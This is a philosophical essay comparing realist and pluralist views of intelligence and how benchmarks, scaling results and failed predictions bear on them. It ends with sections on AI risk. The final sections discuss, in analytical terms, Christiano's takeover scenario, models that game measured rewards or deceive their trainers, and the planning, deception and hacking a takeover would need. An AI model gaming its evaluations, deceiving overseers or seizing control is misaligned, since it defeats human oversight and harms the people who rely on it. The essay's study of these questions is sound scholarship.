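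Zhang and Hardt also measured how sensitive existing benchmarks are to changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding random errors to one task's answer key or adding weak models. They tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. The more the order of the models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more such changes could reshuffle the final ranking. This is awkward for realists, who want varied tasks so that the ranking reflects intelligence in general, but also want the ranking to be stable.

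D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider whether Arrow's theorem makes words like "intelligent" incoherent, so that we could only say "more intelligent in this respect". They find that implausible, because people use such words successfully all the time. One way to avoid this conclusion is to drop the condition that the method must work for every profile. They point out that hardly anyone has extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so perhaps we needn't worry about ranking such a person. That may be good enough for people, but not for AI models and animals, which have the kind of lopsided profiles it would exclude. Besides, weaker versions of the condition lead to similar impossibility results.

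They prefer to let the method use how much better one system is at an ability, not just which system is better. This allows many weighted sums, each with different weights. They conclude that "more intelligent than" is probably vague. One system is definitely more intelligent than another if every acceptable way of combining the abilities puts it ahead. If the acceptable ways disagree about which system is ahead, it is indeterminate which is more intelligent.

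*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) argues that a more flexible view of measurement allows many ways to combine abilities measured on different types of scale, such as one with a true zero and another that gives only an order. Combining them seems even harder when the scales differ, but the paper attributes this added difficulty to too restrictive a view of measurement.

### How much more intelligent

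*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. To infer the size of the difference from the scores, we need a tight link between the test and the skill it samples, and another between that skill and what we care about. A loose link is usually enough to preserve the order.

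The distances between systems on the Epoch index depend on the S-shaped curve used in its model, even though the index's points come from fitting that model to benchmark scores. Lewis notes that straight lines with cut-offs at the top and bottom fit the same scores about equally well.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses time instead. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to the minutes, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks this is absurd, and suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If we count doublings instead, the same measurements put the update at about 1.3 doublings, which sounds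 much more ordinary.

### Choosing weights for a reason

A purpose can fix the weights, so we don't have to pick them at random. A farmer who wants a sheepdog can say how much obedience matters compared with speed, and one dog will then be better for the job. Lewis similarly thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because what customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much capability it adds. A realist can't be satisfied with this, because the ranking changes with the purpose, while realists take intelligence to be the same thing whatever we want it for.

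It is often possible to say more without settling on one purpose. Suppose system X scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two abilities, and Y scores 0.5 and 0.5. Neither dominates. If the first ability has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, X is ahead whenever

0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.5,

which means whenever w is more than 0.2. Anyone who thinks the first ability counts for at least a quarter of the total must put X ahead, however much they disagree about the rest. Taking square roots of all the scores moves the threshold only to about 0.24, so they needn't agree on the units either. With the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.2, however, X needs a weight above 0.43, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that.

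This gives a ranking with fewer gaps than dominance does, and it is close to what D'Ambrosio and Hedden mean by a comparison that is definitely true. The word "reasonable" is the weak point, because a pluralist may say that a bat would set different limits. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who credits humans with "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". Still, some comparisons hold even under very generous limits. A healthy adult crow ranks above a newly hatched one on nearly any weighting of what crows or people care about.

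Prediction might justify a scale more deeply. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so the size of a degree on early thermometers depended on the liquid inside. Physicists improved their theory and instruments together until they had a temperature scale that didn't depend on any one liquid. A scale of intelligence could be justified in the same way if it made simple, accurate predictions about systems and tasks that nobody had used to build it.

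The evidence so far is mixed. A single number is useful for AI models, but the four-axis index predicted scores better. Lewis expects that if people took AI benchmarks and models took IQ tests, a common factor would still appear in each group but would be much weaker. Weights chosen for prediction can also still depend on our purposes, since the weights that best predict school marks may not be the ones that best predict who survives a winter outdoors.

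### Whether every survivor is intelligent

Pluralism has a difficulty too, because if intelligence is whatever thinking suits an animal to its environment, every species that has lasted seems to count as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that this follows from pluralism, and conclude that the word "intelligence" can then no longer be used to tell things apart.

They concede slightly too much. Their definition covers only cognitive strategies, so it excludes a tortoise's shell and an oak's bark, however well they work. The word would still distinguish solutions that involve processing information from those that don't. A word can also be useful even if it applies to everything. Every physical object has mass, and "mass" is useful because objects have different amounts of it.

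But pluralists have given up ranking intelligence, at least between species, so they can't defend "intelligence" the way a physicist would defend "mass". They could still make comparisons within a species and say that one nutcracker finds its seeds more reliably than another. Then they face the question about two people again, since they need to explain why two nutcrackers are similar enough to compare and a nutcracker and a jay are not. Survival is also a poor test of thinking, because an asteroid can wipe out a clever species and a dull one can last for ages on an island without predators. It is even less clear what survival would mean for a language model, whose makers may withdraw it because a cheaper one has come out.

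Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists instead study how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is given its environment and its own features, and how innovative it is compared with others. They call these properties relational, meaning that they hold only for a specific set of species.

Danger is the most useful of the three because we can specify who is harmed and measure how much. Mosquitoes kill far more people than wolves do, and a pluralist can accept that. But the example also shows that danger is no substitute for intelligence, since a mosquito's danger comes from the parasites it carries. To find out whether a system is dangerous because it can plan, deceive or learn, we have to examine those abilities separately, which brings us back to comparing abilities.

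Efficiency depends on what we hold fixed. If we control for every feature of the agent and its environment, we can compare the agent only with itself, which is the self-comparison argument again. If we control only for energy or brain size, we still need a common measure of what an ant and a person achieve with it, and there is no obvious way to compare finding the nest with finishing a tax return.

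Whether a behavior is innovative depends on what is normal for the species. Raccoons often dunk their food in water, so it isn't innovative when one does, but a Japanese macaque that began washing sweet potatoes in the 1950s became famous. Judging each animal by its own species' habits respects context, as pluralists want. Researchers can then compare innovativeness across species by deciding which novel behaviors count and adding them up, which is roughly how Reader and colleagues ranked 62 primates.

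## What each view predicted about AI, and what it implies for risk

Since about 2020, people have made many claims about what larger AI models would and wouldn't be able to do, and we can now compare those claims with what happened. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists draw opposite conclusions from the same results, so more data won't end the dispute by itself. That is true of the general trend in AI progress, which fits both views, but less true of particular tasks that someone had said a model couldn't do.

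### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models get steadily better at predicting text as they grow. With enough training data, each doubling of the number of parameters reduced a standard measure of prediction error by about 5% across a wide range of sizes. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists take such "scaling laws" as a sign that models are converging on a universal algorithm.

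But the error is an average over every kind of text, and it can fall smoothly while a model picks up thousands of unrelated skills. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues showed how this could happen if a model learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those that help most often. If each further skill is useful less often, in a regular pattern, the average error follows the kind of curve that Kaplan's group found. As in Thomson's model of test scores, many independent parts can produce a pattern that looks like the result of a single ability.

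Some abilities also seemed to appear abruptly. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Versions of GPT-3, for instance, got almost no three-digit sums right until they had about 13 billion parameters. Realists could see this as a real leap in reasoning. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps mostly came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose only a completely correct answer earns a mark:

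| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a correct five-digit answer | Chance of a correct ten-digit answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

The model improves by the same amount from row to row, but its score on ten-digit answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods that give no credit for near misses.

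The pluralist described by Oldenburg and colleagues goes further and infers that the models never developed genuine understanding. Schaeffer's result doesn't support that, because it concerns how abruptly an ability appears. A child who gets better at sums gradually can still learn to add. The realist is no more careful, and cites smooth curves as evidence of a universal algorithm and sudden jumps as evidence of real cognitive leaps. The shape of the curve isn't much evidence for realism if the realist would have counted either shape as confirmation.

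### Failures that critics called fundamental

Failures were better tests of each view because critics named particular tasks. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence and attributed its poor planning to a missing component that further training could supply. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, pluralists saw failures at planning, physical common sense and understanding other minds as evidence that human-like thinking needs a different kind of architecture.

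Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the group replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved almost none, which suggested that it relied on familiar wording. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. A year later GPT-5 solved about as many competition problems as LAMA, a well-known specialised planning program, although disguising the wording still lowered its score. Agents can now plan in less controlled settings too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes one that built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent could no longer locate some credentials it had stored.

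LeCun made an unusually clear prediction about physical reasoning in January 2022, when he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots were answering the question correctly. Oldenburg and colleagues also cite tests by Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024) of knowledge about how the everyday world works, on which all 20 language models did worse than people. But the largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, so the tests couldn't show a limit on language models in general. Models still have some trouble with physical reasoning, though. GPT-5 had trouble with tokens hidden in pictures, but the trouble nearly vanished when it got a description in words, which suggests that talking about objects is easier for models than keeping track of them by sight.

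Models' results on understanding other minds are more mixed. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2023) asked models who knew what in conversations that some speakers had left and rejoined, and the models did far worse than people. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but was worse than people at spotting a faux pas.

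Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, claimed more broadly in 2021 that AI systems couldn't "transfer their brilliance to any other domain". Her example was a program that played an Atari game and had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle slightly. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said she would never have dreamed that training on huge amounts of text and images could take AI this far. When her interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, later reminded her of the 2021 claim, she said language models have trained on so much that in a sense they don't need to transfer anything. That may be right, but it makes her old claim almost impossible to test, because any success could come from something in the training data. She still sees odd gaps in what models can do, such as writing a coherent short story and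 then failing to answer questions about it.

The critics were mostly right about the models they tested, but too quick to say that the failures would last. Making the models larger wasn't enough to fix them. OpenAI trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. The model also works through a problem at length before it answers. It was still a language model, so planning didn't need the new architecture that some pluralists had called for, though this doesn't settle whether it plans the way people do.

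### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, and some of the largest gains have come in those areas. By July 2026 an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, one of many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Strogatz told Mitchell that the model had combined two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried before. Mitchell considers that creative, though she doesn't know how many wrong approaches the model tried first.

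She also wondered whether success in pure mathematics would be like Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little in other fields. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Deep Blue could only play chess, while today's language models also write software and answer questions about almost anything. It is harder to answer her other point, that even in physics many questions are badly formulated and have nothing like a proof to settle them.

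Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They rely partly on an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

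The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws along the way, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The experiment was very small, the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models.

More recent tests suggest the same thing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers gave five AI-written papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2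 for novelty.

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because developers can still use the usual training methods on them, although it takes longer, and because skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over.

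Models might get better at choosing research questions because developers trained them on that task, or because extra training in mathematics and code alone improved this ability too. Pluralism can easily explain the first case. Only the second favours realism, because it would mean the abilities have something in common. A developer could test whether this happens, and we would learn more about the dispute from that experiment than from another benchmark record.

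### Whether either view could have failed

LeCun's claim about the table was wrong, and so was at least one famous optimistic claim. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years. Mitchell points out that there is now a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems have beaten doctors on benchmarks. But neither claim follows from realism or pluralism, since a pluralist can think text contains plenty of information about physics, and a realist can think a radiologist's job involves more than reading scans.

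The closest realists come to a real prediction is that abilities will rise together. This has held fairly well among AI models, whose scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, but badly between models and people, who can't be ranked together on a single scale. Pluralists come closest when they claim that a certain kind of system will never do something, and several of those claims have fared badly. More cautious pluralists predict only that a machine's strengths will be distributed differently from ours, and that has held up well. But they don't predict where the weak spots will be, and hardly anyone would have guessed in 2021 that a model would solve one of Erdős's open problems before it could tell when a research paper was finished.

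### Whether fear of superintelligence depends on realism

Oldenburg and colleagues think the two views also lead to different fears. If intelligence is one thing and machines keep gaining more of it, they will eventually surpass us at everything, so realists worry about superintelligence. Pluralists worry about harm in particular areas, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. Oldenburg and colleagues see the same division in policy, and give the EU's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it classifies risks by how people use a system. But the Act also reflects the realist approach, because it has rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

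Some critics of AI fit the pattern. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argue that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Others fit less well. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, regard intelligence as social and relational, which is close to pluralism, but they fear that AI will concentrate power in an engineering elite, which is much broader than harm in one area. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise how uneven AI's abilities are but still take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

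LeCun fits the pattern, but a realist could share his reasons for dismissing the risk. He denies that general intelligence exists, and in 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." But he doesn't think machines will stay behind us. With Goldfeder and colleagues, he wants systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important. He rejects the alarm because he thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build in suitable goals and guardrails.

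The inference from one scale to superintelligence also confuses how well a system performs with how many kinds of task it can do, a distinction Musser draws in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A system might be dangerous because it far surpasses us in a few areas, even if it doesn't surpass us in most.

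### Chalmers's explosion without a scale

The philosopher David Chalmers tried in 2010 to argue for an intelligence explosion without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. He starts from an ability, which he calls G, that amplifies itself, in that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more still. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate. His argument also requires other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning, to grow when G grows, but it doesn't require adding all these abilities up.

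If each generation of AI systems designs a successor that is 10% better at design, the 25th successor will be almost 11 times as good as the first system. David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we shouldn't expect growth to continue like this. Good ideas get harder to find, and it now takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step can also hold up the whole process. In chess and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains. If each improvement is half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the systems will never be more than about 21% better than the first one.

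Thorstad also thinks Chalmers gives too little evidence for proportional growth. Chalmers remarks that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing invent a computer, rather than nothing important. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that another increase of the same size would achieve as much.

Some evidence now comes from inside an AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. This counts against Thorstad, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence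 that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Poor research judgement, of the kind that Kirgis and colleagues found, could also become Thorstad's slow step once AI does most of the engineering.

Chalmers's "10% better at design" needs a unit, so Lewis's objection to scales of capability applies to it too. METR's doubling has the same problem to the extent that it relies on points on the Epoch index. But Chalmers needs a scale for only one ability, which is much less than a realist needs. We can also avoid units of capability by asking how many months researchers would have taken to build the same model without AI's help.

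He recognised that pluralism threatens the other half of his argument. If skill at designing AI grew enormously but few other abilities grew with it, there would be an explosion in AI design, but most of the world's problems and dangers would stay about the same.

### What a takeover would require

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued in the essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that AI systems could end up taking control from people. He starts from the premise that training rewards success at things we can measure rather than actually helping people. A system rewarded for lowering the number of reported crimes, for example, might learn to suppress reports instead of preventing crime.

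For this to end in a takeover, a model would have to carry the habit from training into the real world and be able to get away with it. That might take long-term planning, deception and skill at breaking into computers, but it wouldn't take a higher position than ours on a single scale of intelligence. A burglar has to be good enough with locks and alarms, but doesn't have to be more intelligent than the householder. If abilities are separate, though, a takeover needs several of them at once, and weakness in one could make it fail, just as a burglar who is good with locks but hopeless with alarms will probably be caught.

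The case depends more on whether a habit such as gaming tests spreads to other settings. A pluralist might say that a model which games its coding tests has learned something about coding tests, and that we can infer little from this about how it would run a power station. But a habit can spread without any universal intelligence behind it. If training rewards a model for pleasing the grader in hundreds of different settings, the model can easily learn to do so in general. Oldenburg and colleagues trace the fear of models that deceive their trainers to the belief in universal principles of intelligence, which they say would make such models inevitable. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who set out that fear in detail in 2019, asked which kinds of task and training would make such models more likely, and didn't call them inevitable.

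LeCun and Christiano disagree mainly about whether developers can give a machine the goals they intend. Someone could settle that question without deciding how many kinds of intelligence there are.

The number of kinds of intelligence matters more when developers test a model for danger. If all abilities rose together, a poor score on a general test would be good evidence that a model couldn't deceive people or attack computer systems well. Since models can be excellent at one thing and poor at another that seems easier to us, developers have to test each dangerous ability separately. They also have to think of each ability before they can test for it, which is harder when a model's strengths aren't the ones we would expect in a person.
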